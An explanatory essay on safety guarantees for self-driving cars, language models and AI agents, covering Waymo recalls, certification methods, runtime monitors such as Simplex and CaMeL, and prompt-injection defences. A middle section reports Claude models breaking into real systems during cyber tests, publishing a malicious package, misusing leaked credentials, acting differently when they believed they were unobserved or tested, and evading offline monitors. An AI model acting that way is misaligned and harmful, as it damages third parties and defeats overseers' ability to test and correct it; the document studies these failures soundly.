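Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

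The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It issued two more recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

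A rough estimate of c based on surface streets would have helped little here. Surface streets have construction zones too, but on freeways the software sometimes gave avoiding other hazards too much priority over staying out of a closure. The first mitigations and the later software update did not prevent further incursions.

The incidents came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. The cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The zero-failure bound assumes independent tests, so a thousand safe trips past the same roadworks cannot be counted as a thousand tests of how the system handles roadworks.

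### A failure caused by new software

Waymo traces its school-bus recall to a software release, though the recall might look like another result of expansion. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature designed to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

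Earlier miles without this fault were therefore poor evidence about the new version, even on the same streets. A strict tester would restart the mileage count with every release. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, covering 275 million miles would take more than 16 months, far longer than the 11 weeks between the faulty release and its fix. Developers can reasonably argue that the old miles are still some evidence, because most of the software carries over between versions. It is hard to say how much evidence they provide, because changes can affect old features, as when the school-bus fault arose from an old feature interacting with a changed component.

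The update may not have fixed the defect. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The citations listed in the recall report and the November incursion on Highway 101 did not involve collisions, so they would not appear in the crash rates. Waymo's average crash rate could improve even while its cars broke important traffic rules more often. A test record depends on what the tester counts as a failure, just as a proof depends on its specification.

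### What comparisons with human drivers can support

The published data strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver in the five areas studied. Differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the gap. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while people do not report all of theirs, so the company adjusts the human injury rate upwards, assuming that 32% of such crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company does not adjust the human rate for serious crashes, where the measured reduction is even larger.

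The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo acknowledges there is no reliable mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers, so the comparison cannot show whether its cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures are also annual averages, so they include driving in storms, when Waymo may keep its cars off some roads.

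Waymo says the comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement separately, through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is ready for use. For conditions in which the cars have driven few or no miles, that argument has to rely on other evidence. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is an average over all streets and pedestrians. Far fewer of the miles are near schools, so the rate there could be different without noticeably changing that average.

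## What can be guaranteed about a language model that accepts any text?

Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads, but a chatbot's developer has little control over what people type. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible inputs of length L. If V is 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of a thousand tokens (about two pages of text).

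The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. Verifiers can cover infinitely many numerical inputs by passing ranges of numbers through a network, but text has no such ranges, since no token lies halfway between "approve" and "deny". Agarwal and colleagues argue that practical verification of language models needs a structured set of inputs rather than every token sequence up to some length. One example would be the set of strings that match a fixed pattern.

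### Counting edits instead of distances

The Lipschitz certificates used for images fail for language models, even though these models convert each token into a vector of numbers. They fail because of attention, the mechanism that lets the model relate words to each other. For each token, an attention layer scores the tokens in the text by multiplying vectors together, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average.

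Consider a token with the single value q that attends to two others, with values a and −a. The weights are proportional to e^(qa) and e^(−qa), so the output is

a × tanh(qa),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. At q = 0 the output is 0. If a is 10, moving q by 0.01 moves the output by about 1, or a hundred times as far. If a is 100, the same step moves the output by 76. Since a has no upper limit, no single Lipschitz constant works for every input.

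Designers can replace the dot product in attention with a squared distance, which has a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Agarwal and colleagues add that a tight Lipschitz limit flattens the attention weights, so the model can no longer pick out the one word that matters. The limit also applies to distances between vectors, which do not correspond neatly to changes in a string.

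Certificates for text often use edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers with a version of randomized smoothing that randomly deletes tokens from each copy of the text instead of adding noise.

Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker substitutes five tokens. All five are deleted from 0.9⁵ = 59% of the copies, which are then the same as they would have been without the attack. The attacker can change at most the other 41% of the votes, so a label that had 95% keeps at least 54% and still wins. With six substitutions, the label is guaranteed only 48% of the votes, which is no longer a majority. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a certificate of this kind and identifies substitutions as the worst type of edit for it.

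The classifier has to work on texts with nine out of ten tokens removed. The remaining tokens may be enough to tell sports news from politics, but are much less likely to be enough to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

The certified models are also small. The sentence classifiers that verifiers solved completely in the annual competition had only about 4,000 parameters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids sampling by using convolutional text classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant for edit distance. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified correct answers for 38.80% of articles at one edit and 13.93% at two.

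One or two edits are enough to cover a typing error but not a paraphrase, which can change nearly every word. A single edit, such as inserting "not", can also reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case the label should change. These certificates are also for classifiers, and a chatbot's reply has no label that should stay the same.

### Random prompts from a written program

For chatbots, researchers have mostly stopped trying to cover every input and instead bound how often the model fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. The developer builds a graph whose nodes are, for example, questions, with edges between related ones. A short program walks the graph at random, turns the nodes it visits into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and passes the reply to a judge,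 which may be a simple text-matching rule or another language model. After n runs, a standard formula converts the number of acceptable replies into an interval for the true rate of acceptable replies. The zero-failure bound is the special case in which all n replies are acceptable.

These programs can describe fairly complicated behaviour. In one, the next question in a conversation moves closer to a harmful goal if the model complied with the last one, and further away if it refused. A larger graph doesn't require more samples, and one medical graph has more than 100,000 nodes. But every run must be independent of the others, and the judge must stay the same and carry nothing over between runs.

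Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about simulated driving scenes, with 200 samples per condition. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time at midday in clear weather. In heavy rain the interval fell to between 3% and 10%. But both models did better in rain than in clear weather when asked whether the car needed to stop. The wrong answers about turning were refusals to make a safe turn, so Qwen2-VL may simply have become more cautious. A developer with only the clear-weather certificates could not have predicted the size or direction of either change.

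A second experiment tested whether models reveal private email addresses. It used ten specifications, each with one prompt based on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. Each prompt was preceded by a prefix made from a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, which are meant to get around a model's safety training. The program sampled 50 prefixes per prompt. For each one, a separate verifier called Beaver computed bounds on the probability of a leak across all the replies the model could generate.

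The intervals for the chance of a leak average 10% to 61% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 24% to 48% for a Qwen model with 4 billion. They are wide because they account for both the small sample and the gap that Beaver leaves on each prompt. Each interval holds with 95% confidence, but that confidence does not extend to an average of ten intervals.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval for both models was 1% to 6%. These settings determine how a model picks each token and can make unlikely replies rarer or exclude them. The Qwen model's leak rate therefore went from at most 6% to at least 24% with the same weights and type of prompt.

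An average over random prompts also gives little protection against someone who chooses a prompt deliberately. Suppose the program draws evenly from 10,000 prompts and the model leaks on exactly one of them. The leak rate is 0.01%, so a certificate that puts it near zero is correct. But a user who finds the bad prompt will get a leak every time they send it. In the terms of the previous section, the density ratio B is 10,000.

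### One prompt, many possible replies

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, narrow the input domain to a single prompt. Because a language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, the same prompt can still produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Their goal is to find upper and lower bounds on the chance of a harmful answer.

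When none of the sampled replies is harmful, plain sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the chance of a harmful reply, because a model that never produces one would give the same result. If the true chance is one in ten million, a tester would need to sample about ten million replies to expect one harmful example.

A language model's possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of each branch is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens along it. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

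To find harmful branches quickly, the search uses the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and explores the branches whose activations point most strongly in that direction. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model received a prompt requesting software packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three names. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling bounded the chance of a harmful reply between 0 and 9.2%. The guided search raised the lower bound to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, or an average of at least four harmful replies per hundred million uses of the prompt. At a lower temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens, the search could prove a lower bound of only 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

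This method can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but showing that harm is rare requires an upper bound, which the search does not improve. The 9.2% bound comes from only about 38 replies, and lowering it to one in a million would take millions of harmless replies to this one prompt. The word list is also crude. One reply counted as harmful even though it warned that hacking is illegal and described the package as a network-scanning tool.

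### Filtering the reply and checking the filter

A developer can also change how the model generates text and then certify the result. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a separate guardrail model, trained to recognise unsafe text, checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the guardrail flags a claim, the system deletes it and tries again. The developer then runs the whole system on a set of calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's risk scores, and adds a margin for the limited sample. With 100 prompts and an average score of 2%, the resulting upper bound is about 7% at 95% confidence.

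Kang and colleagues tested this on two collections of harmful requests, with added suffixes optimised to jailbreak the Llama models that answered them. Every configuration they certified for a risk of at most 10% stayed below that level. The method took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten replies and choosing the safest.

The proof of the paper's main theorem bounds only the average risk across replies, although the theorem is worded as if it bounds the risk of each one. A few very harmful replies among many safe ones are therefore compatible with the bound. Risk is also measured by the guardrail's own scores. Because the same guardrail filters the text, any type of harm it fails to recognise passes the filter and leaves the certified risk unchanged.

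A bound on the guardrail's error rate would help. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) provide one for judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Judges are models that classify another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They fine-tune an existing judge on labelled examples and use the same examples to bound its error rate on new ones.

Normally a developer cannot trust a model's score on its own training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Lamb and colleagues limit this by making the fine-tuning so small that it has no room for memorisation. On an 8-billion-parameter judge, their smallest adjustment takes 80 bits to write down. At most 2⁸⁰ different adjustments have that length, and the bound has to allow for the chance that one of them fits the examples by luck. That allowance depends mainly on

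(number of bits × ln 2) / (number of examples).

For 80 bits and BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 examples, this is 0.0002. Ordinary fine-tuning takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, which gives a value of at least 1.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the resulting bound rules out no possible error rate.

With the small adjustments, Lamb and colleagues certified at 95% confidence that judges tested on BeaverTails err on at most 17% to 23% of examples, depending on the judge. Judges trained with ordinary fine-tuning had test error rates 2 to 7 percentage points lower, but this method could not certify them. The bound depended more on the size of the adjustment than on the size of the judge, so the method may also work for judges with more than 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

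In principle, the two kinds of bound can be added. If a guardrail flags at most 10% of replies and misjudges at most 17%, then at most 27% of replies are harmful. This holds only if both bounds cover the same prompts and the same generator, and a bound of 27% would reassure few people.

| Certificate | Inputs covered | Property | Confidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptDel* | All texts within a certified number of edits of one text | The classifier's label stays the same | A high level chosen in advance | More edits, or a different classifier |
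| Chaudhary and colleagues | Random prompts from a written program | A judge accepts the reply at a rate within the interval | 95% | Different prompts or proportions, new model or settings, a changed judge |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | The chance of a harmful reply is at least a stated value | Certain, for the chosen definition of harm | A different prompt, model or temperature |
| Kang and colleagues | Prompts from the same source as the calibration set | The guardrail's average risk score stays below a limit | A level chosen in advance | New types of request or attack, a changed model, guardrail or settings |
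| Lamb and colleagues | Prompts and replies from one fixed generator | The judge's error rate stays below a limit | 95% | A change to the generator, its settings, its system prompt or the mix of prompts |

Commercial chatbots often change in several of these ways. A developer can recompute a certificate after each model update, but users can change the mix of prompts without notice.

### Agents with no fixed list of tasks

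A general agent accepts open-ended instructions for many kinds of task and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nobody has a distribution of its future tasks to sample from. Each action changes what the agent encounters next, so a whole run counts as one sample. If runs take ten hours each, bounding the failure rate at one in a thousand takes 30,000 hours of runs without a failure, and the bound covers only the tasks in the test.

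In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find hidden text on a target machine. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the open internet. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

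Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

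Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. The September assessment withdrew that view. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

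Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. This is almost meaningless as a failure rate because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. In an Anthropic test that recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had paired a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

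### When a model can recognise a test

Statistical bounds require tests that are representative of real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, it may behave differently in each, even when the tasks are otherwise identical.

Suppose a model fails at rate p in real use and on tests it doesn't detect, but never fails on tests it detects. If a share m of tests go undetected, its failure rate in testing is m × p. If 3,000 tests without a failure show that m × p is at most 0.001, then p is at most 0.001/m. This bound is 0.1% if the model detects none of the tests, but 10% if it detects 99% of them, because only about 30 of the 3,000 tests then provide evidence about real use. If the model detects every test, no amount of testing can bound p.

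Nobody knows m for current models. Testers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it suspects a test, but models do not write down everything that influences them. Frequent mentions do not necessarily mean that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, but they make it harder to assume m is close to 1.

Anthropic's incidents seemed to involve the opposite mistake, since Mythos 5 was in the real world but kept writing that it was in a simulation. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is being tested could look worse in testing than in use. But Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5 sincerely believed what it wrote. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the systems as real. In follow-up questioning, the model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer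 would see its answers.

The same problem affects Anthropic's measurements of its newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of the recreated tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In every case they first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and says that building representative alignment tests is an open research problem.

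### What developers say the evidence still supports

Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic checked those safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filters in one released model would have blocked all three, and those in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. These are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer incidents in normal use, but they are based on an understanding of the circumstances rather than a random sample of that use.

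Comparisons between models are also more reliable than absolute rates. If two models are given the same test and are equally likely to recognise it as a test, the drop from 80% to 30% is good evidence of improvement, even if neither rate applies outside the test. The evidence would be weaker if the newer model were better at recognising tests. A failure in testing is informative either way, because it proves that the model is capable of that behaviour.

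In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents. It has signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees.

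Developers can avoid the problem of artificial tests by sampling from real use. With a random sample of last month's conversations, the usual formula bounds that month's failure rate, whether or not the model treated those conversations as tests. The bound does not cover next month's users or the next model, and it depends on a person or a monitor recognising the failures. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, on the transcripts of the incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

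## Can a runtime monitor supply the guarantee that the model lacks?

The monitors that missed the Mythos 5 attack used the model's written reasoning as evidence about its surroundings. A runtime monitor can ignore that reasoning and check each action just before it takes effect. If the check is simple enough to prove correct, the guarantee no longer depends on the model, whatever its size or inputs.

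### How the Simplex architecture works

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, was to let engineers safely test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

Suppose a delivery robot must stay within a metre of its path. Before the robot is used, engineers work out the backup controller's recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can steer the robot back to the path without breaking the limit. This set is smaller than the set of states within the limit. A robot 90 centimetres from the path and heading away from it is still within the limit, but the backup may be unable to turn it in time.

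The robot then repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the backup takes over and keeps control until the robot is well inside the set.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in the recoverable set, and each action the monitor accepts leads to another state in the set. When the monitor rejects an action, the robot is still in the set, so the backup can recover from there. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller picks its actions, so it works equally well for a huge neural network and a random number generator. The control envelopes for aircraft are similar, but Teuber and colleagues tried to prove in advance that a network would obey the envelope, while a monitor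 enforces the rule during operation.

The monitor and backup also have to keep working when the network's software crashes or responds late. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a design that runs the network under an ordinary operating system and isolates the monitor and backup from it on the same chip. If the network misses a deadline, the backup takes over.

### A braking example

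A car with speed v and deceleration b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2b. If τ seconds pass between measuring the distance to an obstacle and applying the brakes, the car also covers a reaction distance of vτ. The monitor therefore has to act while the obstacle is still at least

v²/2b + vτ

away. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, this is 40 + 10 = 50 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least this much room.

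The reaction distance assumes the car holds its speed for that half-second, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. The table shows how acceleration and other changes affect the distance needed.

| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road, constant speed during the reaction time | 50 m |
| The same, but the controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes engage | 57 m |
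| 30 m/s, dry road, constant speed | 105 m |
| 20 m/s, wet road that halves the deceleration, constant speed | 90 m |

If engineers set the monitor for a dry road and the road is wet, it will start braking 50 metres from the obstacle and the car will still hit it at about 14 metres per second. A sensor that overestimates the distance also makes the monitor brake too late. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car immediately leaves the recoverable set, and no monitor can prevent a collision by braking.

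A Simplex guarantee therefore covers any controller, but only in states that the monitor measures correctly and from which the backup can recover. Widening the network's inputs doesn't affect the proof unless the system must also handle a wider range of roads, weather and obstacles.

The recoverable set also gets harder to compute as the number of physical variables grows. Braking in a straight line has a simple formula, but for most machines engineers have to compute the set numerically, often by dividing the possible states into cells. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, as it does with the boxes of network inputs.

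### More than one backup

A small recoverable set makes the monitor intervene often, which wastes the untrusted controller's abilities. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues enlarged the set for a path-following robot by giving it two backup controllers (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, 2026). Both use the same steering method at different settings, with one aiming for 1 metre per second and the other for 1.5. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner. The monitor accepts an action if either backup could recover from the result.

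The recoverable set also depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues computed a separate set for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During a run, the monitor uses only the sets for upcoming bends, so it does not have to assume the worst bend everywhere.

The tests injected faults into the main controller, for example by reversing its steering. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of the path. The monitor's look-ahead is how far into the future it predicts the effect of an action.

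| Test | Look-ahead | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation using the same equations as the proof | 0.05 s | 0.98 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 0.05 s | 3.28 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 0.5 s | 0.89 m |
| Real robot | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| Real robot | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| Real robot | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The 4,000 runs in the first row had no violations, as the theory predicts. The real robot needed a look-ahead 15 times as long before every configuration stayed within the limit. Jäger and colleagues found that value by experiment, so the robot's safety in these tests depends partly on tuning rather than proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and delays to the equations used in the proof.

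The benefit of a second backup was small. In the matched simulation, the main controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup alone. On the real robot with a look-ahead of half a second, each backup alone kept the robot within a metre, but the combination exceeded that limit three times, each time when the system switched directly to the faster backup.

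Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track three times. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and the backup intervened about once per run.

### Protecting perception

The braking rule works only if the car detects the obstacle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex therefore adds a second obstacle detector that uses laser measurements and simple geometry instead of a neural network. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. The guarantee covers small obstacles only at shorter distances, which limits the car's safe speed. With the braking figures above, a guaranteed detection range of 50 metres allows 20 metres per second, and a range of 25 metres allows 13.5 metres per second.

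Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for one that is not in its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues prove that the system still protects against failures of the network's obstacle detector, provided the lane detector is correct. They argue that this condition does little to weaken the guarantee, because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. They rule out using any function that feeds the obstacle detector, since a fault in that function could disable both the detector and its backup.

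Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator in clear daylight without traffic. They made the main network miss a parked obstacle and ran each setup ten times:

| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
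| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle in the next lane. The two safety layers avoided the in-lane obstacle by stopping, which ended the run.

The proof assumes that sensors work and that obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues point out that an obstacle moving away only leaves more room, so the result also applies to some motorway driving. It does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road. The lane assumption may also be weaker than it looks, because their definition treats two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both use the same camera and laser data. A fault in a shared earlier stage could then corrupt lane and obstacle detection together, which the guarantee does not cover.

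### Judging a whole mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission, for instance by skipping a required stop or running out of fuel. Tsai and Hariri (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) built a monitor that simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission.

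Each method was run 108 times in a simple highway simulator with faulty commands injected. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs without a monitor, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did no better. The mission monitor raised the figure to 73%. With only one step of lookahead, the figure was 52%, because the monitor often detected problems too late to fix them.

In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback activated but could only slow the car and follow the lane, which does not help a car that has to reach a checkpoint across heavy traffic. The car also failed on driving safety in 24 of the 30 cases, so this fallback is not a backup in the strict Simplex sense. A monitor that predicts more kinds of failure needs a backup that can recover from them, and a backup that can replan a whole mission is much harder to verify than one that brakes.

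### CaMeL's separate plan

Software agents act through tool calls, such as sending an email or transferring money. A monitor between the model and its tools can block any call that breaks a rule. As with Simplex, the guarantee then covers any model, including one an attacker has manipulated.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a team chat and send him the time of a meeting:

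1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts an address and sends a message to it.
2. A separate model, which has no access to tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

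Malicious text in the chat may change the address that the second model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program. The policy can then block the program from sending sensitive information to an address that came from an untrusted source, and neither protection requires a model to recognise the attack.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that CaMeL is substantially more secure than defences based on prompts or tool filtering on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. They describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

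CaMeL's design restricts what users can ask for. A user who tells the agent to "do everything on the list in this document" wants the document to determine the actions, which CaMeL prevents. The planning model can write a program that chooses between known branches, but it cannot write one for steps it has not seen.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when agents delegate work to each other, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as a trusted instruction. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the agents also passed on the labels that show where data came from, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

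### Rules that cover a whole task

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule such as "every security incident must end up resolved or escalated". Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's program into a finite set of states and check such rules on every path through it before any tool runs. They keep the number of states finite by assuming each loop can repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

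In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write policies as logical rules about what influenced an action. One rule blocks any external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, even when several steps separate the message from those sources. Checking such a rule always finishes with a definite answer.

For the guarantee to hold, the monitor must intercept every relevant action and receive accurate facts about what happened, and the policy must match what the user intends. Any of these conditions can fail in practice, just as a configuration error defeated the isolation in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

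Blocking a bad call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, released in November, address this by verifying a plan before the agent starts. People first turn a company's written policy into formal rules, with help from a language model. One airline rule requires the agent to check that no flight on a booking has already taken off before cancelling it. For each task, the model writes a plan, and Dafny, the program verifier that Tobler and colleagues used, checks three properties:

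- Every tool call meets the conditions in the tool's description.
- The plan cannot get stuck.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. A monitor then checks each call as the agent carries out the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows what else the agent can do.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and general computer work. Soteria had no policy violations with any model, while all the other methods had some. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation, and Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative in each comparison.

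The monitor reduced rule violations to zero. On the airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke rules 12 times with one model and 22 times with another, because they did not always follow their plans.

The absence of violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules are right, because the same rules defined a violation and determined what the monitor blocked. He and colleagues checked the rules by hand, and while auditing the results they corrected some and added missing ones. The guarantee also assumes that tools behave as described.

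Task completion is a more independent test because the benchmarks define it separately from Soteria's rules. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
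| General computer work (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, where a written policy sets out the standard procedures, Soteria helped the model complete far more work. These large gains did not carry over to general computer work, where the model went from completing 13 tasks to 8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. The other two models completed as many tasks as before or slightly more. These numbers are too small to establish that Soteria makes general computer work harder.

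The apparent gain over the 11.6% also depends on the rules. One rule for general computer work requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An agent that skipped this step did not count as successful, even if the file was correct.

### What happens with general rules

Soteria's rules are specific to one set of tasks. A general agent would need rules that apply to almost any task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules. Each requires permission before one type of risky action: deleting something, making a payment, sending data outside, changing settings or switching off protections.

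Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without running the agent again. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of runs that contained no attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, since making payments is a normal part of a banking agent's work.

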